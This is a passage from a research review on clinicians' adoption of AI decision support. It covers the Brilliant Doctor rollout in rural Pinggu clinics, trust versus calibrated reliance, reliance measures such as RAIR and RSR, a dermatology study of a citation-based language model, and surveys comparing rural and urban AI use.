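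Part of fit's apparent strength may come from how the scales are worded. Zheng and colleagues define fit as the degree to which a clinician believes that CDS would enhance job performance, which is nearly Davis's definition of perceived usefulness. If the two scales measure almost the same thing, a coefficient of 0.508 between them is unsurprising. All three hospitals are also in the top tier of the Chinese system, so the survey cannot show how clinicians rate fit when the software recommends a scan and their hospital has no scanner.

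In European general practice, ease of use seems to have even less to do with whether doctors use a tool. *The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* (Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko, 2026) reviewed 65 studies covering 24,994 general practitioners (GPs) and coded each study under TAM's headings. Usefulness was high in 56 studies. Ease of use was negative in 43, neutral or unclear in 22, and clearly positive in none, yet the review judged that GPs were using the technology in 63. Most of the studies concerned telemedicine, patient portals and similar tools. Only seven concerned AI or CDS, and they followed the same pattern. Usefulness was high in six of them, and ease of use was negative in four and neutral in three.

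Fuger and colleagues conclude that GPs use digital tools because they have to. This is plausible for electronic records, which GPs can hardly refuse to use, but less so for AI. The review counts all seven studies of AI and clinical decision support as showing actual use, although one was a survey in which only 20% of British GPs reported using generative AI. The review also mixes ease with fit, because its definition of ease covers how effortless a tool is to learn and use in everyday practice. A GP who has to enter the same information in two programs may find each one simple to use and still resent the extra work.

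### Brilliant Doctor in Pinggu

For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed fit in person. All 18 first-tier clinics in Pinggu, a rural area near Beijing, received an AI system called Brilliant Doctor in early 2019. First-tier clinics are the lowest level of the Chinese health system, and rural patients must go to one before a higher-tier hospital will see them. Pinggu's 18 clinics and two general hospitals serve more than 400,000 people.

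The researchers had no connection with the developer or with the government agency that chose the system. They visited that summer, about six months after it was introduced. Six clinics agreed to take part. The team observed for four to six hours a day over ten days and interviewed 22 clinicians, including surgeons and four specialists in traditional Chinese medicine.

Brilliant Doctor opened in a window beside the patient's electronic record. It listed three possible diagnoses, each with a confidence percentage, and suggested tests, drugs and treatments further down. Clinicians could type their notes as usual while the software picked out symptoms, or click through about 50 screening questions. The designers had meant the click-through option to make the work easier.

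The AI system suited a consultation in which the doctor takes the history, records it, makes a diagnosis and chooses a treatment, one step at a time. Doctors in Pinggu did several of these at once, typing while the patient talked, and had usually settled on a diagnosis by the time they finished entering the symptoms. A visit took about 2 to 4 minutes.

One clinician said that a doctor typically saw 75 patients a day. The click-through took at least ten minutes per patient, so using it for everyone would have taken at least 12.5 hours. The figure of 75 may be high, since another clinician described a similar load as the year-end peak, but even 50 patients would have taken more than eight hours.

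Selective use might fit into the working day if patients arrived at a steady rate. About 80% came for a repeat prescription or needed a referral, which leaves 15 out of 75 with a new and minor illness. Ten-minute click-throughs for those 15 would take 2.5 hours, and four-minute visits for the other 60 would take 4 hours, for a total of 6.5. But patients in Pinggu came without appointments, and several often stood in the doctor's room at once, interrupting with questions, so one ten-minute consultation would have held up all of them.

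Much of the advice was also impossible to follow. None of the six clinics had a CT scanner, and regulations limited the drugs they could stock. One physician described an older man with a history of bronchitis who had become short of breath after flu. The software could identify the tests he needed, but the clinic could not do them, and the physician would have referred him to a hospital anyway. Even a correct diagnosis could be unusable. For example, first-tier clinicians were not authorized to record "hypertension" and could only note high blood pressure and refer the patient for examination.

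Brilliant Doctor had no link to the clinics' laboratory or pharmacy systems, so it made suggestions without test results and recommended drugs that were out of stock. Clinicians kept handwritten lists of the drugs the pharmacy had that week. If they prescribed a drug that wasn't available, pharmacy staff phoned and asked them to change the prescription.

Other faults simply made the tool harder to use. The window popped up whenever a clinician opened a record, took up a third of the screen and could cover the "Save" or "Exit" button. Most clinicians had received very little training, and a few did not know some features existed.

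### Rare use and high praise

Clinicians rarely used Brilliant Doctor during visits, yet Wang and colleagues report that 18 of 20 participants thought it already supported their work. (The researchers interviewed 22 people and do not explain the difference.) Under TAM, one would expect people who find a tool this useful to use it often.

The simplest explanation is that the clinicians valued the tool for rare cases. One physician said the clinic seldom saw unusual diseases, but a list of alternatives helped when it did. Such a tool can be worth having even if a doctor opens it only twice a week. A survey item such as "I would find the system useful in my job" doesn't measure how often a doctor uses the system, so she could strongly agree with it and still ignore the software for 74 of her 75 patients.

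Clinicians also praised different parts of the software. Some often used its search engine to look up drugs, since the clinics' systems had no internet connection. Between patients, one physician opened the collection of similar cases to learn from them. Others valued the warnings about drug interactions, which they previously had to look up in a table on the wall. These features fitted the day better than the click-through because they took little time or could wait until the queue had gone.

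Several clinicians said they compared their own diagnosis with the software's and looked again if they differed. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, their review of 21 interview and observation studies, more than half of them from the United States. Clinicians who disregarded a prediction had often reconsidered the case first, by ordering another test or asking a colleague. A tool can therefore affect care without changing the final decision, but a doctor with two minutes per patient and no laboratory has little chance to reconsider.

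Politeness may account for some of the praise. The heads of the clinics helped recruit the participants, who may have hesitated to criticise a system the government had installed. Wang and colleagues had no usage logs, so they based "rarely" on what they saw and what clinicians told them. They studied only the six clinics that agreed to take part, all in one area close to the capital. Their findings may not apply to remote districts, where a quiet clinic might have time for the click-through but lack the electricity to run the system.

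TAM can explain much of this. The pop-up and the lack of training would lower ratings of ease, and the help with rare diseases would raise ratings of usefulness. But the queue, the repeat prescriptions and the missing scanner are needed to explain why clinicians rarely use a tool they find so useful, and these are not beliefs about the software.

### Whether facilitating conditions already cover this

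These facts largely fit UTAUT's definition of facilitating conditions. *Application of a Framework for Information Technology Use and Individual Performance* (Thompson, 1996) describes such conditions as "objective factors which make utilization easy or difficult", and a crowd of waiting patients makes use difficult. However, UTAUT measures beliefs about these conditions, using a few general items. The table matches some of the facts from Pinggu to the closest items.

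| Fact in Pinggu | Closest questionnaire item | What the answer would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The window covers the "Save" button | Ease of use | Which button, and on which screens |
| The click-through takes ten minutes | Ease of use, or having the necessary resources | Visits last 2 to 4 minutes |
| No link to laboratory or pharmacy | Compatibility with other systems | Which link is missing |
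| The software suggests a CT scan | Usefulness, indirectly | The clinic has no scanner |
| Clinicians may not diagnose hypertension | Usefulness, indirectly | The rule that forbids it |

The scanner is the clearest problem for the defence. A doctor in Pinggu could truthfully agree that she had the resources necessary to use Brilliant Doctor, because she had a computer with the software on it. But she lacked the resources to act on its advice, which the item does not measure. In Thompson's framework, facilitating conditions affect whether people use a system, while the actual fit between system and job, together with the user's skill, affects whether using it improves their performance.

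Researchers could answer much of the criticism by adding better survey items, such as "The tests it recommends are available here." But they would first have to visit the clinic or ask its staff open questions to learn that missing tests were a problem.

The general score may be enough for a health service that only wants to forecast demand, since facilitating conditions correlated with intention as strongly as usefulness did in the surveys that Dingel and colleagues pooled. But a manager who has to decide what to fix needs to know which conditions are lacking. A clinic without a scanner and a clinic without a reliable connection could both score 2 out of 5, and faster internet would help only the second.

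### What language models change

Language models have removed most of the need for a click-through because they can read notes in the form clinicians write them, as AI Consult does. Wang and colleagues suggested that speech recognition could one day fill in the record from the conversation, and software that drafts notes this way is now used in primary care. Coverage has also widened. Brilliant Doctor had no codes or medicines for traditional Chinese medicine, but *DFGLM-TCM* (2026) describes a language-model system built for it. After a one-month demonstration at three primary-care hospitals, 23 of 35 physicians said the system was compatible with their workflow. This is encouraging, but it is only opinion from a short trial, and a third of the physicians did not agree.

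Doctors in Pinggu used templates for repeat prescriptions and often had no time to ask about a patient's history, so their notes would have given even an excellent model little information. Recording conversations with patients would help less there than in a quiet consulting room, because many of them spoke in dialect and several might talk at once.

AI tools still often lack links to other systems. A language model cannot warn that a drug is out of stock unless it has access to the pharmacy's stock list. *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, a 2026 study protocol, cites evidence that poor connections between systems affect more than half of AI projects in health care. It lists weak digital infrastructure and gaps in training among the main barriers in rural and low-resource settings. At least three of the 11 studies in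 *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, did not report whether clinicians received any training or support.

Connectivity may be a greater obstacle now than it was in 2019. Pinggu's clinics kept their record systems off the internet for security, and Brilliant Doctor worked offline. Many language models run on remote servers, so a clinic like these would have to change its security rules or run a model on its own machine, which someone would have to maintain. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* (2026) recommends that developers make sure a tool works on a slow connection and study the clinic's workflow before installing it.

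Better reading does not guarantee advice that a clinician can act on, either. In one of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, an emergency physician said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis risk score because it had not helped them decide what to do next. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the output within their existing workflow, while the experts talked more about technical characteristics and performance figures. A doctor in Pinggu could not have used an accuracy figure to decide what to do about a scan she could not order.

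Language models reduce the obstacle of time but don't remove it. Median consultation times in the Nairobi studies were 11 minutes or more, several times as long as those in Pinggu. A doctor who sees 75 patients a day and spends half a minute on advice for each one adds more than half an hour to her day, and any safeguard that makes her stop and check the advice adds more.

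## Trust, acceptance and calibrated reliance

Trust does not fully explain whether clinicians who have time to read software's advice will follow it. Adoption researchers usually explain the decision by trust, but clinicians sometimes follow software they doubt and ignore software they trust. A clinician's trust in a tool also does not show whether its advice on the next patient is right.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Distrust is the expectation that the tool will mislead or harm, which is more than a lack of trust. Acceptance is willingness to have and use the tool as a whole. Reliance is behaviour that occurs in individual decisions, when a clinician lets a particular piece of advice determine what she does.

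Clinicians' trust in software does not always match their reliance on it, as three invented cases show. A nurse practitioner trusts the panel's advice on antibiotics but cannot rely on it when the recommended drug is out of stock. A locum distrusts the same software because he has seen it miss a case of meningitis and expects it to mislead him again, but he relies on it for a child's drug dose at two in the morning, when nobody at the hospital answers the phone. A newly arrived nurse has never opened the panel because her login doesn't work, and a researcher would be wrong to count her non-use as distrust, since she has no opinion of the software.

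Acceptance can also be high without reliance. A doctor may keep the AI advice panel open all day and vote to renew its licence, yet decide every diagnosis before she looks at the panel. If she diagnoses leptospirosis and then sees the same diagnosis on the panel, the advice matches her decision but did not affect it.

Lee and See use "distrust" differently, to mean any trust that falls short of what a machine can do. They would say that a clinician distrusts an excellent tool if she thinks it is merely decent. This report calls that underrating the tool, which she may still be glad to have.

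### Trust as a cause of intention

Trust entered the technology acceptance model (TAM) through research on online shopping. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) studied experienced online customers and added trust to the model as another cause of the intention to use a shop's website. They found it as important as usefulness and ease of use. They meant trust in the seller, who might overcharge customers or misuse their card details. In a footnote, they excluded trust in a technology, arguing that a technology can be capable and reliable but has no integrity or benevolence.

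Researchers who survey clinicians now also model trust as a predictor of intention, but they usually ask about trust in the AI. In *How physicians embrace AI*, Cicin and Gürkan (2026) surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye between June and September 2023. Their model combined TAM with the theory of planned behaviour and placed trust between the other beliefs and the intention to use AI.

| From | To trust | Directly to intention |
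|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.171 | 0.284 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.277 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Attitude | 0.038 (not significant) | 0.537 |
| Subjective norm | 0.237 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Perceived behavioural control | 0.111 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Trust | | 0.141 |

Trust plays a modest role in Cicin and Gürkan's model, although they call it pivotal. The direct effect of usefulness on intention is 0.284, while its effect through trust is only 0.171 × 0.141 = 0.024. Trust correlates with intention at 0.478, but most of that association disappears once the model includes the other beliefs, above all attitude. Trust was the largest contributor in the surveys that Dingel and colleagues pooled. The results may differ because UTAUT leaves out attitude, and a physician who likes the idea of AI will probably also report trusting it.

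Ease of use had the largest effect on trust, and it also helped build trust among the shoppers Gefen and colleagues studied. This is worrying for clinical software, because a clear screen makes a tool pleasant to use but is not evidence that its diagnosis is right.

The questionnaire did not define AI, so it is also unclear what these physicians were trusting. Because 71% of respondents said that their institution did not use any AI, most of them could not have been comparing their trust with a tool's record at work. The survey recruited physicians from 38 cities through social media and e-mail, and only 19 of the 414 were general practitioners, so it is a poor guide to rural practice.

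Schulz, Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists' acceptance*, asked about more specific uses. Their 164 respondents worked in gastroenterology in the Asia-Pacific region, mostly in public hospitals, and two-thirds had used AI at work. A favourable attitude to AI had no clear direct effect on acceptance, but affected it indirectly through trust and belief in accounts of AI's success. This supports the idea that clinicians judge an application on more than whether they like AI in general.

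The questions, however, gave respondents little chance to express caution. One trust item was "If tested properly, the findings of AI can be trusted", which a clinician could agree with while believing that the tool in her hospital had not been properly tested. To measure acceptance, Schulz and colleagues described three cases in which a colleague reports that an algorithm did well. In one, the algorithm points to a polyp during a colonoscopy, the colleague takes an extra biopsy, and the algorithm proves right. Respondents then rated whether they believed the colleague and would accept the method. Since no case included wrong advice, the survey could not measure which respondents would have rejected it. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the AI could be trusted.

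The paper also misreports its headline figure as the share of variation in acceptance, 47%, that the paths through trust and belief account for. The 0.467 in its results is the sum of four indirect effects, which means that respondents whose expectations of AI were one point higher tended to rate acceptance about half a point higher.

Much of the wider research also aims to raise trust. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies, 17 of them set in hospitals and five in primary care. They note that trust is worth having only in a system that deserves it, then list eight themes to guide efforts to increase trust. Improving some of these, such as clinical reliability, would make a tool more trustworthy, but training and usability could raise trust in a tool that is no more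 trustworthy than before.

### Trust that matches reliability

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined trust through accidents and waste. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Advice to raise trust would have suited the mill operators, who trusted their machines too little, but not the ship's crew, who trusted theirs too much.

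Lee and See start from Fishbein and Ajzen's theory, as TAM does, and treat trust as an attitude within it. They add a comparison that TAM lacks, between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and call the match between the two calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes as capability changes, and specificity is whether people trust particular functions at particular times or only the system as a whole.

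Suppose that a diagnostic panel is right for 95% of chest infections and 50% of infections caught from animals. If two-thirds of patients have chest infections and the rest have infections caught from animals, the panel is right for 80% of patients overall. A clinician expects it to be right for 82% of chest infections and 75% of animal ones, which averages about 80%. Her trust is well calibrated on average, and it has some specificity because she rates the panel separately for each type of infection. But its resolution is poor, because she expects a gap of 7 points where the real gap is 45. She will therefore follow the panel too readily when a patient has an infection caught from animals.

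People who trust automation highly do not necessarily use it carelessly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment, outside medicine, that first measured how inclined people were to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's performance. One surprising experiment is not enough to establish this, but it is a reason not to treat a high trust score as a sign of overreliance.

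Physicians seem to notice differences in how capable models are, up to a point. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated analyses of nine written cases, some produced by language models and some by other physicians. Models that scored higher on standard medical tests generally got better ratings, but the ratings improved less and less as test scores rose. This could be what Lee and See call poor resolution, here among the best models. It could equally mean that higher test scores add little to a model's clinical reasoning, in which case the physicians were right to rate the best models similarly.

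### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The difference between the two traditions comes down to a short calculation. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *c* be the chance that a clinician accepts right advice, and *w* the chance that she accepts wrong advice. Then:

overall acceptance = qc + (1 − q)w

Calibrated reliance depends on the gap between *c* and *w*. A clinician with perfect judgement would have *c* = 1 and *w* = 0. A clinician who ignores the quality of the advice has *c* = *w*, whether she accepts nearly all of it or hardly any.

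Suppose two clinicians each see 100 patients using a tool that is right 80% of the time. Clinician A accepts 75% of both right and wrong advice. Clinician B accepts 90% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice.

| Out of 100 patients | Clinician A (c = 0.75, w = 0.75) | Clinician B (c = 0.90, w = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 60 | 72 |
| Rejects right advice | 20 | 8 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 15 | 3 |
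| Rejects wrong advice | 5 | 17 |
| Total accepted | 75 | 75 |

A and B both accept 75% of the advice, so a manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell them apart. But A accepts wrong advice for 15 patients and B for 3, and A also rejects correct advice more than twice as often.

The same problem arises with other numbers. With *q* = 0.8, an acceptance rate of 75% is compatible with any value of *w*. A clinician can reach 75% by rejecting all the wrong advice and accepting about 94% of the right advice, or by accepting all the wrong advice and about 69% of the right advice. No target rate would solve this, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, notes that researchers have not agreed on one.

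The scores in adoption models have the same limit, since they describe the tool as a whole. A model built from them may predict how often clinicians consult a tool, and perhaps how much of its advice they accept, but it cannot predict how much of the accepted advice is correct.

Stated trust is only a moderate guide to how often people follow AI advice, right or wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on an AI system tended to follow its recommendations more, with a correlation of 0.425. Stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice.

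A score that accounts for whether the advice is right can also mislead. Many researchers measure the share of decisions in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice, which in the notation above is qc + (1 − q)(1 − w). This score distinguishes clinician A, at 65%, from clinician B, at 89%. But when a tool is usually right, people can raise their score just by agreeing more. If A starts to accept 85% of all advice, still without regard to its quality, A's score rises to 71%.

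In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people became no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Good decisions and lucky ones

Sorting advice into right and wrong relies on hindsight. Suppose everything known about the farmer makes leptospirosis 90% likely, the panel recommends treating it, and the nurse practitioner agrees. If he turns out to have influenza, she has accepted wrong advice, but she made a sensible decision. Even the best clinician will therefore have a *w* above zero, and B's 15% may be close to the lowest anyone could achieve with the information available.

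In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own judgment. They divide the shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

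If A and B faced the same patients and started with the same opinions, and those opinions differed from the AI's in every case, their reliance levels would be equal. The whole difference between their results would be discrimination loss. The division also matters for choosing a remedy, because telling A how accurate the panel is might correct the overall rate, but A would still need a way to recognise a doubtful recommendation.

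The calculation also assumes that advice is either right or wrong and that clinicians either accept or reject it. Treatment decisions often fit neither assumption. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive care clinicians work through cases from real patients' records with an AI tool that recommended fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the tool throughout, some followed at least part of every recommendation, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others negotiated, for example by following one part of the advice and delaying another. Explanations increased clinicians' confidence in the AI but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

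Nobody may ever know which treatment would have been best for a particular patient with sepsis. In such cases *q*, *c* and *w* have no clear values. The argument works best for diagnoses that a test can later confirm and for warnings about known drug interactions.

### Whether experience corrects the problem

Defenders of adoption models can reasonably reply that perceived usefulness changes with experience. A clinician who follows bad advice will see some patients do badly, think less of the tool and consult it less, while a colleague who gets good results will consult it more. Over time, clinicians' opinions of the tool should come to match its performance, and their use of it should follow their opinions. TAM would then track calibration indirectly, even though it has no term for accuracy.

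People's reasons for using a system may change with experience. In Gefen, Karahanna and Straub's *Inexperience and experience with online stores*, potential customers' intention to buy depended on trust alone, while repeat customers' intention also depended on how useful they found the site. The study compared different groups of customers, so it does not show that individuals' reasons changed over time. Shoppers also find out within days whether they received the right order, while clinicians may not learn as quickly whether AI advice was correct.

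To correct how much they rely on AI advice, clinicians need prompt feedback, enough cases and a stable tool. Feedback is often missing because, when a nurse practitioner overlooks an infection, the patient may recover at home or go to a hospital that never tells the nurse practitioner what it found.

Even where some feedback arrives, it may cover too few cases. Suppose the clinician uses the panel for ten patients with fever each week, or about 500 a year, and later learns the confirmed diagnosis for 5% of them, or 25 cases. If the panel is right 80% of the time, about five of the 25 will be errors, spread over several diseases. She may conclude that the panel is imperfect, but five errors are too few for her to learn where it tends to fail.

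A tool may also change before clinicians have learned its faults, as AI Consult did when Penda rebuilt it. The new version was probably better, but clinicians who had learned which of the old version's comments to ignore might have had to relearn this for the new one.

Even when all three conditions hold, an accurate opinion of the tool's average performance is not enough. Suppose clinician A learns that the panel is right 80% of the time, decides this beats unaided judgement, and accepts all its advice. A now accepts wrong advice for 20 patients in 100 instead of 15. To become more like B, A has to learn the signs that a recommendation is doubtful, such as an unusual infection or sparse notes. Experience can teach those signs, so the reply is partly right, but a single score for usefulness would not show whether A had learned them.

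Little is known about how often clinicians learn in this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers had seldom followed how it develops over time. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments.

### RAIR and RSR

Researchers need to know what a clinician would have decided without the AI to tell whether the clinician relied on its advice or simply agreed with it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier work for inferring reliance from a single decision that people made after seeing the AI's advice. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review avoid this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then letting them change their answer.

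In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right

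RSR = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong

A clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never follows it has the reverse. Perfect judgement would give 100% on both. In the earlier notation, RAIR is *c* measured only where the clinician's first answer was wrong, and 1 − RSR is *w* measured only where it was right.

A drawback of the restriction is that a doctor could do fairly well on both measures without examining the advice. People are often less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so she would only need to change her answer whenever she felt unsure. Her patients would still benefit, but she would have no protection when she was unsure and the AI was wrong.

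### Forty-six dermatology physicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these measures to study doctors. They built CORA, a system that searches a medical library, answers questions with a language model and shows the passages it used. In the August 2026 study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions online. Nearly all had finished specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after it.

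Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers did not warn them that some of CORA's answers were wrong or tell them afterwards which ones were.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions.

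| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | RAIR (success) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | RAIR (failure) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | RSR (success) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | RSR (failure) |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Neither |

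RAIR was therefore 110/171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%), and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). These physicians changed 64% of their wrong answers when CORA was right, and gave up 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. They were not following CORA blindly, which would have brought RSR close to zero.

Although the two rates are almost equal, physicians failed to take right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. They therefore missed more than three times as many right answers through underreliance as through false reliance, the focus of the study's title. The counts differ because CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). A physician who copied every CORA answer could have expected to beat the assisted average of 82.6%.

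If a tool is clearly more accurate than its users, following it blindly can produce fewer errors than questioning it imperfectly, which complicates the case for making clinicians more sceptical of AI. The argument has limits here because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA classified the information in its library as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. Rural clinicians can't select their patients that way. Following the tool blindly also means that every error it makes will reach a patient.

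### When a citation seems to support the answer

CORA's citations were meant to help physicians check its answers. The results depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one cited passage supported the answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93/121 (76.9%) | 17/50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8/23 (34.8%) | 23/25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw support, they switched to CORA's right answer 77% of the time and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 34% and 8% without apparent support. Perceived support therefore went with a greater readiness to switch, but not with a better ability to separate right advice from wrong. The gap between the two rates was 12 percentage points with support and 26 without it.

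It was still reasonable to pay attention to the citations. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported the answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation because it makes the answer look verifiable.

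Being wary of unsupported answers also had a downside. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 decisions in the right-hand column. When physicians stayed with their own answers, they were right 23 times and wrong 33 times.

The study does not establish that citations caused these results. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have judged the cited passages more favorably. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look without any help, although none did in the 44 decisions where both their first answer and CORA's were wrong.

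The setting also differs greatly from a rural clinic, since most participants were trained specialists answering written questions in their own field, with no patient waiting. A nurse practitioner who sees a rare rash twice a year would probably start with more wrong answers, so right advice could correct her more often, and she would have fewer right answers for wrong advice to overturn. She might also find it harder to notice that a passage about the right disease does not prove the diagnosis.

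The RSR figures are the least certain in the study because they rest on only 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparent support. With support, the 95% confidence interval for RSR runs from 17% to 53%. Overreliance is harder to measure with better tools because they give less bad advice. The red alerts that the panel reviewed in the Kenyan trial, for example, included only about 40 cases of bad advice. Researchers who want a precise estimate of overreliance therefore often add errors to the advice deliberately.

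## Do rural clinicians distrust AI advice?

People who claim that rural clinicians distrust AI advice usually also claim that these clinicians use it less than urban clinicians do, that distrust is the reason, and that the distrust is mistaken. A health service that believes all of this will try to persuade its clinicians to trust the advice. That won't help if the clinics have no software, and it is harmful if the software performs badly on rural patients.

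The idea that rural doctors are reluctant to use new technology fits an older view of how technology spreads. Brown and Davis (2025) note in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* that theories of innovation have long placed rural communities among the last to adopt new tools.

### Rural and urban use

The largest comparison, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), analysed survey answers from US hospitals about predictive AI, which classifies patients or gives them risk scores. Two smaller surveys asked GPs about their own use of AI. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,006 GPs in the UK, and *Artificial intelligence in general practice in Germany* (Werner, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 154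 in the state of Saxony.

| Setting and date | What counted as use | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2024 | Predictive AI within the electronic record | 56% | 81% |
| UK GPs, February 2024 | Generative AI for clinical work | 11 of 115 in villages (10%) | 43 of 172 in the largest cities (25%) |
| GPs in Saxony, winter 2024–25 | Any AI in the practice | 3 of 16 (19%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

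All three surveys found lower use in rural areas, but each defines "use" differently. A US hospital counts as a user even if its software only predicts which patients will miss appointments. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital and may not know how many doctors look at the risk scores. The German figures include speech recognition and billing.

The German comparison is also very small. Of the 16 rural GPs, 3 used AI, so the 95% confidence interval for the rural share runs from about 4% to 46%. Only 9.5% of the GPs whom Werner and colleagues invited completed the survey. AI use also did not fall steadily from cities to rural areas, since 30 of 51 GPs in small towns used it, a higher share than in the cities.

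The evidence from other countries is much thinner. A Canadian physician survey, whose questionnaire appears in Beauséjour (2026), records whether doctors serve a rural community, so it could be used to compare rural and urban doctors, but a breakdown of AI use by community size is not readily available. *Exploring plausible futures for artificial intelligence in rural healthcare* reports that people in very remote Australian communities see a GP 3.3 times a year on average, compared with 6.3 times in metropolitan areas, but these figures measure access to doctors, not doctors' use of AI. In Cameroon, *Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence* found health workers willing to adopt AI, but the sample was mainly urban and the paper calls for rural studies. The review by Chan and colleagues lists one publication from Australia and none specifically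 from India or an African country. It is therefore unclear whether rural clinicians in these countries use AI less than urban ones.

The American figures are also going out of date quickly. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81% of US physicians in a national survey used AI at work, more than double the share in 2023. Rural doctors must account for some of that growth, but the overall figure does not show how much.

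These surveys support the claim that rural hospitals and GPs in the countries studied have been less likely to use AI. None of them measured reliance, so they don't show whether rural clinicians who see AI advice are less likely to follow it.

### Trust among clinicians and patients

Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, come closest to finding that rural physicians trust AI less. In 2023 they surveyed US physicians at academic institutions. They asked whether physicians would use AI at work if permitted, but only put the question to those who could not use it or did not know whether they could. Among those asked, 68 of 94 rural physicians (72%) said yes, compared with 538 of 646 urban physicians (83%).

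The difference is statistically significant but small, and a physician might decline because she sees no need for AI in her work rather than because she distrusts it. Nearly three-quarters of the rural group were willing, so even this result is weak evidence that rural physicians distrust AI. The sample also came through residency programmes, which train new specialists, so it probably missed many doctors in isolated practices.

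A more recent survey found no noticeable difference in attitudes toward AI between rural and non-rural clinicians. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care* (Vimalananda, Kragen and Leibowitz, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 170 primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Health Administration, 53 of whom worked in rural locations. Overall, 71% were more enthusiastic than apprehensive about using AI tools, and clinicians who already used AI had more positive attitudes.

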